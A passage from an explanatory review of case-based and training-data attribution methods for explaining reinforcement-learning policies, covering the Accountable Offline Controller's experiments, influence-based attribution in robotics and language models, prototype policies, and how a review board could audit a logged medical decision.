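|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (1, −1), (0, 1) | 2 | 1.4 |
| (−10, −0.05), (10, −0.05), (0, 0.05) | 1 | 10 |

Volume is a poor measure of similarity. The second triangle is the better choice under the definition because it has the smaller area, even though two of its cases are very unlike the new one.

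The implementation mostly avoids this problem because it searches only the 2(d + 1) nearest cases. Sun and colleagues introduced the limit to save computation, since finding the smallest hull means comparing combinations of cases. For a belief vector with 4 entries, the method chooses 5 cases from the nearest 10, which gives 252 combinations. For 20 entries, it chooses 21 from 42, which gives about 538 billion. They report that the practical method processes 100 candidate actions in less than ten seconds, which would be fast enough for many treatment decisions but not for balancing a robot.

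Limiting the search to the nearest cases changes what a large residual means, because the residual can be positive even when the belief vector lies inside the hull of the full dataset. This can happen when all of the nearest cases lie on one side of the vector, so that no mixture of them can reach it, and the case that would complete the hull is slightly farther away on the other side. The theorem about the full dataset doesn't cover the hull that the controller uses.

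### Two pendulums with opposite controls

The main experiment used a simulated pendulum that a policy must swing up and balance by applying torque. Sun and colleagues made a second version in which torque acts in reverse, and combined records from both. A good action for one pendulum is harmful for the other, so the policy must infer from the recent history which one it is controlling. The two pendulums represent patients who respond differently to the same treatment.

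The comparison included three methods that don't base their actions on particular cases. Model-predictive control learns how the system responds and plans ahead by simulating actions. Model-free reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions directly. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions. The other two methods copied actions from the nearest past cases. These are the average scores over eight runs, with higher scores being better:

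| Method | 100,000 recorded steps | 300,000 steps | 600,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Offline Controller | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.6 |
| Model-predictive control | −1.5 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | −4.1 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Behaviour cloning | −423 | −225 | −127 |
| One nearest neighbour | −557 | −690 | −513 |
| Several nearest neighbours | −849 | −671 | −646 |
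| Average of the recorded behaviour | −308 | −246 | −209 |

The controller did far better than the behaviour in its records, so it was not merely imitating that behaviour. Its lead over model-predictive control at 100,000 steps is weak evidence of an advantage, because its scores had a standard deviation of 1.39. The lead was clearer at 600,000 steps, where the two methods had standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.26.

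The large gap between the controller and the neighbour methods is harder to interpret, because they differ in more than the hull. The controller learns a space in which distance relates to outcomes, while the neighbour methods use a hand-picked distance, which Sun and colleagues criticise. The controller also tries out 100 actions and picks the best, rather than copying one. Comparing it with a neighbour method that used the same belief vectors and candidate actions would show how much the hull itself contributes.

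#### Changing the filter and the pool

Two further tests on the pendulum varied the controller's settings. The first changed the share of candidate actions that pass the residual filter:

| Share of actions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.05 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 | −503 |
| 1.0 | −853 |

Without the filter, the controller did worse than the average of its records. This is strong evidence that high values for poorly supported actions are often wrong, and that taking the maximum selects those wrong values. Keeping only 30% of the actions lowered the score slightly, probably because it left fewer actions to choose from.

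The second test varied the number of nearest cases in the pool. Pools of 20 and 100 cases scored −1.25 and −2.06, but a pool of 10 scored −510. Sun and colleagues say the pool should roughly match the dimension of the belief space, because a smaller one forces the controller to extrapolate. They also list a score of −670.51 for a pool of one. That score and its standard deviation are identical to those of the method that uses several neighbours at 300,000 steps, so it may not come from a separate run of the controller.

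Both settings work only within a narrow range, and that range differs between tasks. In a maze with two gates, keeping 10% of the actions gave a score of 6.97, while keeping 30% gave 2.58. Keeping 50%, the best setting for the pendulum, gave −3.10, almost as bad as the −3.20 from keeping 70%. Sun and colleagues recommend sampling many actions and keeping a small share of them, which agrees with both results.

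Several settings can be compared in a simulation by trying each one, but a hospital can't test them on patients, so it would have to estimate each policy's results from old records. A common method is importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients who received the treatment that the new policy would choose. If doctors chose that treatment only 2% of the time, each such patient counts 50 times, and a few unusual recoveries can dominate the estimate.

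For this reason, *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes staying closer to current practice. Its method fits a decision tree to doctors' choices and builds policies from the most common treatments in each group of patients the tree identifies. Allowing fewer treatments keeps the policy closer to what doctors already do, which makes estimates of its results more reliable. In data on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, some of these policies appeared to do better than current practice. A doctor can read the whole policy in advance, but the tree explains each decision with a general rule and a common treatment rather than individual cases she could examine.

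### Combining the routes of four experts

Sun and colleagues used another maze to show how the supporting cases change during a task. The controller had to travel from (0, 0) to (16, 0), but no expert in the records had made the whole journey. Two experts went from the start to the middle of the maze, one to an upper gate at (8, 16) and the other to a lower gate at (8, 8). Two more went from those gates to the goal. Each expert contributed 250 routes.

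At the start, the controller drew cases from both of the first two experts. It then chose one gate, relied on the matching expert, and switched to one of the other two experts after passing through. Near the goal, where the last two experts' routes overlap, it drew on both of them. The useful result is that the controller could join partial routes into a complete one. The list of supporting cases is not itself a finding, because the controller always has one.

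The researchers then changed how often the first expert's routes appeared in the records, by copying them or removing some, and ran the controller 100 times at each rate:

| Rate of the upper-gate routes | Runs through the upper gate |
|---|---|
| 4 times the original | 76 |
| Original | 42 |
| A quarter of the original | 17 |

The share of runs that reached the goal hardly changed. It was 92 out of 100 at both the original rate and a quarter of it. Sun and colleagues present this as a way to adjust the controller to a user's preferences without retraining it.

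Removing routes should affect the choice because it changes which hulls are available, but copying them should make no difference. An exact copy has the same belief vector and outcome as the original, so it adds no new position to the space, and the smallest hull around any point gives the same value as before. The effect of copying must therefore come from something outside the definition, most likely the limited pool, since four copies of one case take up four of the 2(d + 1) places and push other cases out.

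This makes the controller sensitive to how often something appears in the records, even when the repetition adds no information. The route through the upper gate is longer, about 36 units compared with 23, measured in straight lines from the start to the gate to the goal. Copying records of the longer route made most runs take it. If a hospital's records contained duplicates, or came mostly from one ward, its controller could choose certain treatments more often for the same reason.

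### Copying doctors' decisions about oxygen

Hospital records often contain no reward, and without one the controller can't value an action. Sun and colleagues therefore built a variant that imitates the people in the records, which they call the Accountable Behavior Clone. Its belief vector depends on the observation and history but not on a candidate action, and its linear map predicts the action itself. The variant finds the smallest hull around the belief vector and mixes the recorded actions:

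action = Σ wᶜaᶜ

With a yes-or-no treatment, this is a weighted vote. If cases with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 received oxygen and one with a weight of 0.2 did not, the result is 0.8 in favour of oxygen. The formula replaces the network's output for each case with the action the doctor took, so it matches the network's output only if the network fits those cases perfectly.

Averaging can be dangerous when the action is a quantity. If half of the relevant experts steer towards the upper gate and half towards the lower one, their average leads into the wall between them. The original controller avoids this because it chooses one candidate by its value.

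Sun and colleagues tested the variant on records of more than 6,000 patients from the general medicine floor of a large medical centre in California. The data included 8 fixed facts about each patient and 35 measurements that changed over time, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The task was to predict whether doctors used an oxygen therapy device. Over ten runs, the variant was about as accurate as a neural network that copied the doctors directly. A linear model and a nearest-neighbour method were less accurate.

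Accuracy in this test means agreement with the doctors, so it can't show whether they used too much or too little oxygen. It also doesn't evaluate the part of the original controller that compares outcomes.

The hull may also help to identify doubtful decisions. Suppose each belief vector is a single number. Patients at 1, 2 and 3 received oxygen, and patients at 6 and 7 did not. A new patient is at 3.4. His three nearest neighbours all received oxygen, so a neighbour search shows complete agreement. The smallest hull around him runs from 3 to 6, so it includes one patient who received oxygen, with a weight of 0.87, and one who did not, with a weight of 0.13. The decision is still oxygen, but the doctor can see that the patient lies between the groups.

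Sun and colleagues support this argument with plots of selected patients, but they don't report how often a mixed hull accompanies a wrong prediction. A mixed hull may also reflect the shape of the data. If the two patients without oxygen were at 60 and 70 instead of 6 and 7, the one at 60 would still appear in the explanation.

### Harder machines and unfamiliar actions

On a simulated moon landing with a million recorded steps, the controller again performed about as well as the best alternative, scoring 254 compared with 255 for model-free reinforcement learning. The recorded behaviour scored 185. Model-predictive control, which had done well on the pendulum, scored −96 because it failed to learn a good model of the reward. With only 100,000 recorded steps, the controller's results varied widely and averaged 101, below the recorded behaviour's 150.

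A two-legged walking robot exposed a clearer weakness. Each action consists of four numbers, and 100 random actions cover a four-dimensional range thinly, with only about three values in each dimension. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried drawing the candidates from a behaviour-cloning network:

| Method | Score on the walking task |
|---|---|
| Controller with uniformly random candidates | −90 |
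| Controller with candidates from the cloning network | 277 |
| Cloning network alone | 209 |
| Average of the recorded behaviour | 202 |

The combination had the highest average, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the standard deviation was 83 for the combination and 96 for the cloning network. The instructions for Sun and colleagues' released code list scripts for the pendulum, maze and hospital experiments but none for the walking robot.

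Using another network to propose actions weakens the accountability that the controller was built to provide. The past cases explain why the controller preferred one proposal to the others, but not why the network never proposed a different action. In a hospital, the best treatment might be missing from the proposed actions, and doctors couldn't tell from the supporting cases.

The researchers also used the walking robot to test whether the residual can detect unfamiliar conditions. They had a trained network control the robot and added random noise to its actions after 500 steps. Over ten runs, the residual stayed close to zero during steady walking and rose clearly once the noise began, while the reward fell. This was a fairly easy test because the action is part of the belief vector, so the noise can affect the residual directly. A change in the robot's surroundings might be harder to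 detect.

Sun and colleagues designed the controller for tasks with few action dimensions, which they consider typical of medical treatment. They say that tasks with more dimensions would need a more efficient way to sample actions, and they suggest extending the controller to systems that continue to learn from new trials.

### Explaining a language model's reward with a hull

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the hull to language models in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Liu and colleagues want to explain why a bad response received a high score.

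The reward model ends with a linear layer, so its score is θ · φ, where φ is the latent representation of a prompt and response and θ contains the layer's weights. Each training example is a comparison, which they represent by the difference between its two responses:

Δ = φ(preferred response) − φ(rejected response)

The method first finds the point in the hull of all these differences that is nearest to the bad response's representation. It then looks for a set of comparisons whose hull contains that point and whose total distance from it is as small as possible. This rule avoids the flat triangle described earlier, because the distances from its corners to the point add up to about 20, compared with 3.8 for the compact triangle. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it efficiently. The algorithm instead starts with the closest comparison and adds more until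 their hull contains the point.

Liu and colleagues describe the selected comparisons as the training data that led to the bad response. To correct the response, they train the reward model to assign a lower probability to the human preferences in those comparisons. They then fine-tune the language model with the new rewards while keeping it close to its old behaviour on prompts it already handled well. They report that this improves the responses.

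The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the selected comparisons caused the problem. If the bad response's representation is exactly Σ wᵢΔᵢ, its score is Σ wᵢ(θ · Δᵢ). Training the reward model to reverse the selected preferences lowers each θ · Δᵢ, so if the representations stay fixed, the bad response's score must fall, whichever comparisons originally raised it. Retraining the reward model without the selected comparisons would directly test whether they caused the problem.

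## Tracing the decisions of a trained policy back to its training data

When a policy doesn't consult past cases, researchers can try to work out afterwards which training data led to a decision. This can support the claim that the policy would have acted differently without certain data. Researchers can also build a few stored cases into the policy and have it compare each new situation with them, much as the Accountable Offline Controller does with a whole dataset. This design supports the claim that the policy computed its action from those cases.

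### Records that change a policy's estimated value

A few odd records may determine the estimate of how well a treatment policy would do. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find such records so that doctors can inspect them. Each record is a transition, which consists of a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. Its influence is

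|estimated value without the transition − estimated value| / |estimated value|

The researchers flag every transition with an influence above 5%. Their main estimator estimates a treatment's value by averaging over similar recorded cases and working backwards from later states. If a flagged transition leads to a state where nobody in the records received the treatment the policy would choose, the data can't be used to evaluate the policy. Otherwise, a doctor judges whether the transition is typical.

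On a cancer simulator, where the true value is known, the method flagged nothing in a dataset that gave an error below 1%. In a smaller dataset that gave an error of 38%, it flagged a sequence that led to a dead end. Two more datasets needed a doctor's judgement. The flagged patients were typical in the dataset with an error of 8% and extreme outliers in the one with an error of 23%.

The researchers then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure, using 6,863 transitions from 346 intensive care patients. The method flagged six transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure. An intensive care doctor noticed that the patient was otherwise stable and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another, treatment seemed to start one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After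 the researchers corrected these records, the method no longer flagged them.

This check can miss errors that occur in groups. Suppose the estimate is an average over 50 similar patients, of whom 45 have an outcome of −2 and the other five have −7 because of the same recording error. The average is −2.5. Removing one of the five changes it by only 3.7%, so the method flags none of them, although removing all five would change it by 20%.

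The flagged transitions also don't explain the policy's choices. In the hospital study, the policy learned from a separate set of 346 patients, not from the flagged transitions. Even the list of influential records depends on the estimator, as Gottesman and colleagues found when they applied three other estimators to the same simulated data.

### Retraining without a cluster of trajectories

In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a way to explain a trained policy's actions using trajectories, which are sequences of observations, actions and rewards. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues described the method and tried to reproduce its results in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024). *TREX* (2026), which applies trajectory explanations to policies with several objectives, justifies using trajectories on the grounds that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of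 experiences, not a single data point.

1. Encode each training trajectory as a vector, and group the vectors into clusters.
2. For each cluster, train a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
3. Compare the new policies' actions with the original policy's action in the state of interest.
4. Attribute the action to a cluster whose removal changes it. If there are several, favour the one whose removal changes the dataset's overall embedding least.

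The clearest results came from a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. The training data had 60 trajectories in ten clusters. The original policy's estimated value at the start was 0.307, and it fell to 0.287 without the most important cluster. That cluster received half of the attributions on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over five random seeds. Many attributed trajectories never came near the square where the agent made its decision, so a search for similar states would have missed them.

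The results were weaker in the four other environments. The policy trained on all the data had the highest estimated value in the video games Seaquest and Breakout, but not in Q\*Bert or on a simulated running robot. Only the grid world's clusters clearly matched recognisable behaviours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the original code only for the grid world and wrote the rest themselves, so some failures may be due to differences in the set-up. They also criticise the method for attributing each action to a single cluster.

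That restriction matters when clusters are interchangeable. If two clusters both train the agent to turn right, removing only one may change nothing, just as removing one of the nine similar patients barely changed the predicted risk. Two policies trained on the same data can also choose different actions by chance, so a fair test would retrain on all the data with several seeds and count how often the action changes. In one grid-world example, the original policy preferred to go right, but without the attributed cluster all four directions were equally good. The cluster explains why the original policy preferred right, but the new policy's choice of direction is arbitrary.

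The researchers also showed 20 people four trajectories for each of two decisions and asked which best explained the action. About 72.5% of answers chose one of the two attributed trajectories, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They considered the study too small to show that people can identify the right trajectories.

A long trajectory can also contain several behaviours. A submarine in Seaquest might fight, surface for oxygen and fight again, and only one of these may be relevant to the decision. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into segments with a single behaviour and attributes actions to those segments.

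### Which demonstrations made a robot fail

Robots often learn by copying human demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's success. They first estimate its action influence, which is how much giving it more weight in training would raise the probability of an action that the robot took in a test run. They then take the outcome into account:

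score = average over test runs of (R/H) × Σ action influence

H is the length of the run, and R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Suppose a demonstration's action influence averages 3 per step in a successful run and 5 in a failed one. Its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so it contributed more to the failure than to the success, and removing it should improve the policy.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up. The researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but left the bin's appearance unchanged. The robot slid the bin in every run and always failed. Each failure counted as −1, so the demonstrations that had most encouraged its behaviour got the lowest scores. Policies trained on data chosen using these scores succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

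In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. A white background was more common in demonstrations of a horizontal pull, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, even if another book lay on top and would fall. The method identified horizontal pulls with a white background as harmful, and retraining raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Each policy had only 25 test runs, but these improvements are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

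Retraining tests the selected demonstrations only as a group, so it doesn't test their order. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on another, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. *TUCO* (2026) also uses influence functions, to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots.

### When the policy collects its own data

Demonstrations stay the same when the policy changes, but in online reinforcement learning the policy's actions produce its next training data. One record can therefore affect both the weights and all the data the policy collects afterwards.

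Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid much of this difficulty by looking at one training round at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and making limited updates to the policy. As in TracIn, they score each record by the inner product of the gradient of its training objective and the gradient of either the probability of a chosen action or a substitute for the policy's total reward.

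In a driving simulation, a car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the records that most influenced this decision showed slowing down with a good result, or another action with a bad one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with a vehicle just ahead. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. The same decision can therefore have quite different explanations depending on the training round.

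The most harmful records often had wrong estimates of advantage, which is how much better an action was than the policy's average. Filtering out harmful records let the policy match ordinary PPO's performance in 20–67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues tried several filtering rates and reported the best one for each task, which makes the savings look somewhat larger than a user should expect. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score doesn't mean the final policy would have been different without the record.

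Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that "without the record" can mean two things. Suppose a learner tries drug A, which fails, then tries drug B, which works, and ends up recommending B. If we remove the first record but replay the second, the learner still sees B work and recommends it, so the first record has no effect. If we let the learner collect its second record again, it may try A again and never discover B, in which case the first record has a decisive effect. In a two-round example, Rege finds that the two effects can have opposite signs. The difference between them becomes small when the learning rate is low and the policy keeps trying every action.

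*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing a record over several rounds, including how the removal changes the data collected later. In a moon-landing simulation, some records looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. The researchers tested their scores on two simulated robots by retraining without subsets of the data and letting each new policy collect its own experience. The scores' correlations with the actual results were 0.19 and 0.22, which is higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14 but still weak grounds for blaming a particular record.

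Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference to the correlations, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the effect had little time to grow. The researchers say it could be larger in other settings.

### Filtering a language model's own answers

Developers also use PPO to improve a language model's reasoning by training it on its own answers to questions. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) score each answer before training on it. The score is the inner product of the gradient of the answer's PPO loss and the gradient of the model's loss on a validation set of solutions that people prefer. They discard answers with negative scores and weight the others in proportion to their scores.

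They tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using questions about mathematics, physics and everyday behaviour. It did significantly better than the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. On one set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model got 46% right, compared with 40% under ordinary PPO. Some of the gain may come from the preferred solutions, which give the method information that ordinary PPO lacks. Discarding answers at random did worse, but a better control would also train the PPO baseline on the preferred solutions.

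Correct answers with negative scores contained flawed reasoning more often than those with positive scores, according to labels from GPT-4o. These labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked answers. The scores therefore contain some information about how the model reached an answer as well as whether it was right, but they don't show which training answers led to a particular response from the finished model.

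### Policies that compare each situation with prototypes

PW-Net, which Kenny and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds prototypes to a trained policy. The prototypes are a few example situations. PW-Net compares their latent representations with that of the current situation and computes the action from the similarities. The prototypes explain the system's actions if PW-Net controls it, but they explain only an imitation of the original policy if that policy stays in control.

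*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects prototypes automatically from the policy's trajectories, arguing that human selection is expensive, hard to scale and inconsistent between environments. Human knowledge can still help. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), a policy with prototypes performed best in three of four cases, and prototypes designed with human experience did better than learned ones.

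Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, use prototypes to model how doctors treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An encoder turns a patient's history into a vector z, and the model compares z with the vectors of ten earlier patients:

similarity to prototype j = exp(−‖z − zⱼ‖²)

The model uses only the two most similar prototypes to keep explanations short. It multiplies their similarities by learned coefficients, adds a constant, and converts the results into treatment probabilities with softmax. During training, the model regularly moves each prototype to the nearest real patient history.

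Suppose there are only two options, treating or waiting, and the constant is zero. A new patient is at distance 0.5 from one prototype and 1 from another, which gives similarities of 0.78 and 0.37. If the coefficients in favour of treatment are 2 and −1, the total is 1.19 and the probability of treatment is 77%. The model learns these coefficients from all the patients, whereas the Accountable Offline Controller mixes the recorded outcomes of the cases it chooses.

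Matsson and Johansson use the model to examine estimates from importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier. By these estimates, a policy that never gave drugs seemed to do better than the doctors, which is hardly credible. The prototypes split the estimate into contributions from different kinds of patient. If doctors almost never left patients like one prototype untreated, the records contain little evidence about how those patients would fare without drugs. A doctor can spot this problem much more easily from the prototype's history than from thousands of weights.

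### Computed from a case or changed by its removal

A prototype can be essential to a computation and still have little influence, because an almost identical patient could replace it if we removed it and retrained. Thousands of other patients shaped the encoder and the coefficients but never appear in an explanation. Retraining can show that a group of trajectories mattered, but not how the original policy used what it had learned from them.

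The methods also differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Claim it can support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | This estimate of the policy's value would change without the record | An exact formula, with no refitting for each record |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Policies trained without this cluster chose another action | One training run per cluster, before repeats |
| Agia and colleagues | Removing this demonstration would probably change the success rate | About as much computation as training the policy, plus 25–100 test runs |
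| Hu and colleagues | This record pushed the policy towards an action or a higher reward in this round | One gradient per record, usually repaid by training on less data |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Removing this record would probably change the policy several rounds later | Gradients and second derivatives across several rounds |
| Prototype policies | The policy computed this action from its similarity to these cases | Training the prototype model once, then a few comparisons per decision |

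Training with less data isn't always faster. Liu, Tang and colleagues used their scores to filter training data and matched ordinary PPO with over 40% less new experience on average. But their procedure trains twice on each stretch of data, and it took longer overall on two of six tasks. For language models, Shu and colleagues report that scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per answer, or roughly a minute for each batch of 512. Discarding answers shortened training enough to make up for this time.

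Clustering reduces the number of policies that must be retrained. The Seaquest dataset had 717 trajectories in eight clusters, so the method needed eight new policies instead of 717. Repeating each run with five seeds, and training five more policies on the full data to measure chance differences, would bring the total to 45. Training that many is manageable for a video game but rarely for a large language model.

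## What a reviewer can check in a decision explained by past cases

When a treatment goes badly, the patient's family or a hospital review board may ask why the system recommended it. People use the word "accountability" both for being able to examine such a decision and for someone being obliged to answer for it. Explaining the decision with past cases provides only the first.

### A basis for the decision, and someone to answer for it

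Sun and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that a decision has a supportive basis. In one of their examples, an accountable decision about allocating ventilators is based on comparing the likely outcomes with and without a ventilator.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, ranging from fines to bad publicity. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because they separate being held to account from merely providing information. He does not count transparency alone as accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes.

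If a hospital published the past cases supporting every decision its controller made, those decisions would be accountable in Sun and colleagues' sense, but not in Bovens's if patients had nobody to question about them. A surgeon who must explain an operation to a medical board is accountable in Bovens's sense, even if no past case guided the operation.

Past cases help a review board ask better questions about a decision. If the board sees three patient records given to explain a treatment choice, its doctors can ask why a man with healthy kidneys received a treatment based on results in patients with kidney disease. They can do little with the fact that a network's weights produced a high value for that treatment.

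The past cases don't identify who should answer for the decision. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises a review by Wieringa, who adapted Bovens's definition of accountability to algorithms and concluded that several actors owe explanations at different stages of a system's life. In a hospital, these might include the developers who trained the encoder, the staff who maintain the records, the manager who set the limit on residuals and the doctor who followed the recommendation.

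The forum may also include more than a regulator. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to the accountability relationship. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct is almost always entitled to demand an explanation, which would include the patient if the decision harmed them in this way.

### An audit of one logged decision

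Forums usually examine conduct after the fact, so they need records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show what it did, and records *about* it, which describe how people built, tested and deployed it. An audit of the Accountable Offline Controller needs both kinds.

Suppose the outcome is the number of days a patient spends without complications, and the hospital rejects any action with a residual above 0.5. The log for one decision contains the two candidate actions from the earlier example and a third, C:

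| Action | Weights | Outcomes of the cases | Value | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 10, 8, 2 | 7.8 | 0.1 | Chosen |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 12, 9 | 10.8 | 2.0 | Rejected for its residual |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 8, 7, 7 | 7.4 | 0.2 | Lower value than A |

The reviewer can look up the three patients behind action A and check that they received A, or something close to it, and that the log records their outcomes correctly. An error in a recorded outcome changes the action's value by the error times the case's weight. If the first patient really had 9 good days instead of 10, the value of A falls from 7.8 to 7.3, and C becomes the better choice. Because one wrong entry can reverse a close decision, the reviewer can start with the cases that have the largest weights.

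With the stored encoder, the reviewer can recompute the belief vector and check that the residual is 0.1. To judge whether 0.1 is small, the reviewer also needs the residuals from ordinary decisions and the rule in force at the time, because a threshold set at a quantile can allow an action with poor support.

A reviewer can check how much the outcomes vary. Their weighted standard deviation is 3.0 days for A and 0.5 days for C. The controller chose A because its average was 0.4 days higher, although one of A's three supporting patients did badly. A doctor might reasonably prefer C. Sun and colleagues let users replace the total reward with another measure, including one that is sensitive to risk. If the measure were the square root of the number of good days, which gives less credit for each extra day, A would score 2.713 and C 2.719 with the same weights, so the controller would choose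 C. The reviewer should therefore ask who chose the measure.

B was rejected although it had the highest value. Its large residual is evidence of a gap in the records, not of harm from B. By contrast, the controller never considered a treatment that is missing from the log. If the log contained only A and its three cases, a reviewer could not see B's value and residual or tell which treatments were never considered. The log would also lack the comparison of alternatives that Sun and colleagues' ventilator example calls for.

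If a hospital has retrained the encoder or added patients since a decision was made, running the decision again may select different cases. The log therefore needs to record the exact encoder, case base, settings and code, as well as the random seed used to generate the candidate actions. With these, a reviewer can reproduce the original decision and then change one component at a time. If changing only the case base produces the new decision, the change in patient records explains the difference.

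Software can record all of this automatically, but Chappidi and colleagues point out that some records, such as the reasons for a user's action, need human input. Unless the doctor records why they followed the recommendation, a board can reconstruct what the controller did but not how the doctor used its advice.

### What the log leaves open

A reviewer can confirm every number in the log and still not know why the encoder placed these patients close together. The hospital could replace the encoder with a distance that people choose and understand, but Sun and colleagues object that ordinary distance captures the structure of patient histories badly and that histories of different lengths are hard to compare at all. Testing the encoder is more practical. The reviewer can change one entry in the patient's record and see whether the supporting cases change, or retrain the encoder from another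 random seed and see whether it selects the same cases. If the retrained encoder selects different cases, the original list was partly due to chance in training. The faithfulness tests described earlier can also help, but none of these tests shows that the encoder's measure of similarity makes medical sense.

People who edit the case base can also change the policy's decisions, as the maze experiment showed by copying and deleting routes. This lets a hospital follow new clinical guidelines, but it also lets someone remove inconvenient cases. If an administrator deletes the patient with 2 good days, and a similar patient with 8 takes his place at the same weight, the value of A rises from 7.8 to 9.0, the spread falls from 3.0 days to 1.0, and the residual may barely change. A reviewer who saw only the new log would find no sign that a similar patient had done badly on A. To prevent this, the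 hospital can keep dated copies of the case base, record who made each edit and why, and rerun a fixed set of test patients after every change. The editor then becomes an actor in Bovens's sense, whose conduct a forum can examine.

Accurate records can still mislead when only three noisy outcomes support an action, but the reviewer can check more cases. If the next 50 most similar patients who received A averaged only 5 good days, the three in the log probably did well by chance.

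Past decisions may also have been wrong or biased. The variant that copies doctors' use of oxygen will reproduce their mistakes, and its supporting cases will make those mistakes look well founded. The original controller is partly protected because it compares outcomes instead of counting how often doctors chose each treatment. But it can only compare treatments that patients received. If doctors rarely offered B to women, a woman's belief vector for B may lie far from every recorded case. The filter, which protects patients from unsupported guesses, will then reject B, and the new records will contain even fewer women who received it.

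To detect this pattern, a reviewer would have to compare the rejected actions across many men and women with similar conditions, because a residual of 2.0 in a single logged decision looks the same whatever caused it. If the filter removed B much more often for women, the hospital could investigate whether there was a medical reason.

### Ten clinicians' opinions

An audit also depends on whether people can use what they see. Crabbé and colleagues surveyed ten clinicians about the earlier example of Joe, whose predicted death SimplEx explained with two patients, Bill and Max. The explanation also gave scores for the features that related each of them to Joe. The clinicians rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral:

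| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 (1 strongly) | 1 | 3 (1 strongly) |
| Giving all the examples equal weight loses valuable information | 5 (3 strongly) | 3 | 2 (both strongly) |
| It is important to know which features make patients more or less similar | 9 (5 strongly) | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the patients in the corpus | 4 (1 strongly) | 1 | 5 (3 strongly) |
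| The prediction for Joe would be doubtful if Bill had not died of his cancer | 6 (2 strongly) | 1 | 3 (2 strongly) |

With only ten people, the support for feature scores is clear, but the other results are too close to distinguish. The scale was also uneven, with three ratings below neutral and two above.

The survey measured clinicians' opinions about a single case, and none of them had to decide whether a prediction was wrong. The last statement comes closest to testing how they would use the explanation, but they had to imagine a different outcome for Bill. A doctor who says she would doubt a prediction might still accept it on a busy ward, or might doubt correct predictions as often as wrong ones.

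### Whether examples help people catch errors

Controlled studies measure how well people judge predictions by giving them some that are wrong. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 lay people and 11 experts could judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Some saw heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, and others saw the nearest training images. Overall, the heatmaps were no more effective than the training images. When distinguishing dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

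That result favours examples mainly by comparison with a weak alternative. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) reported a more positive result in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. Participants made better decisions with examples than with feature importance, and feature importance made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and concluded that people override a model when their own intuition about the outcome, the features or the model's limits conflicts with what they see. Examples can provoke such a conflict, for instance when a doctor notices that a supposedly similar patient is nothing like her own.

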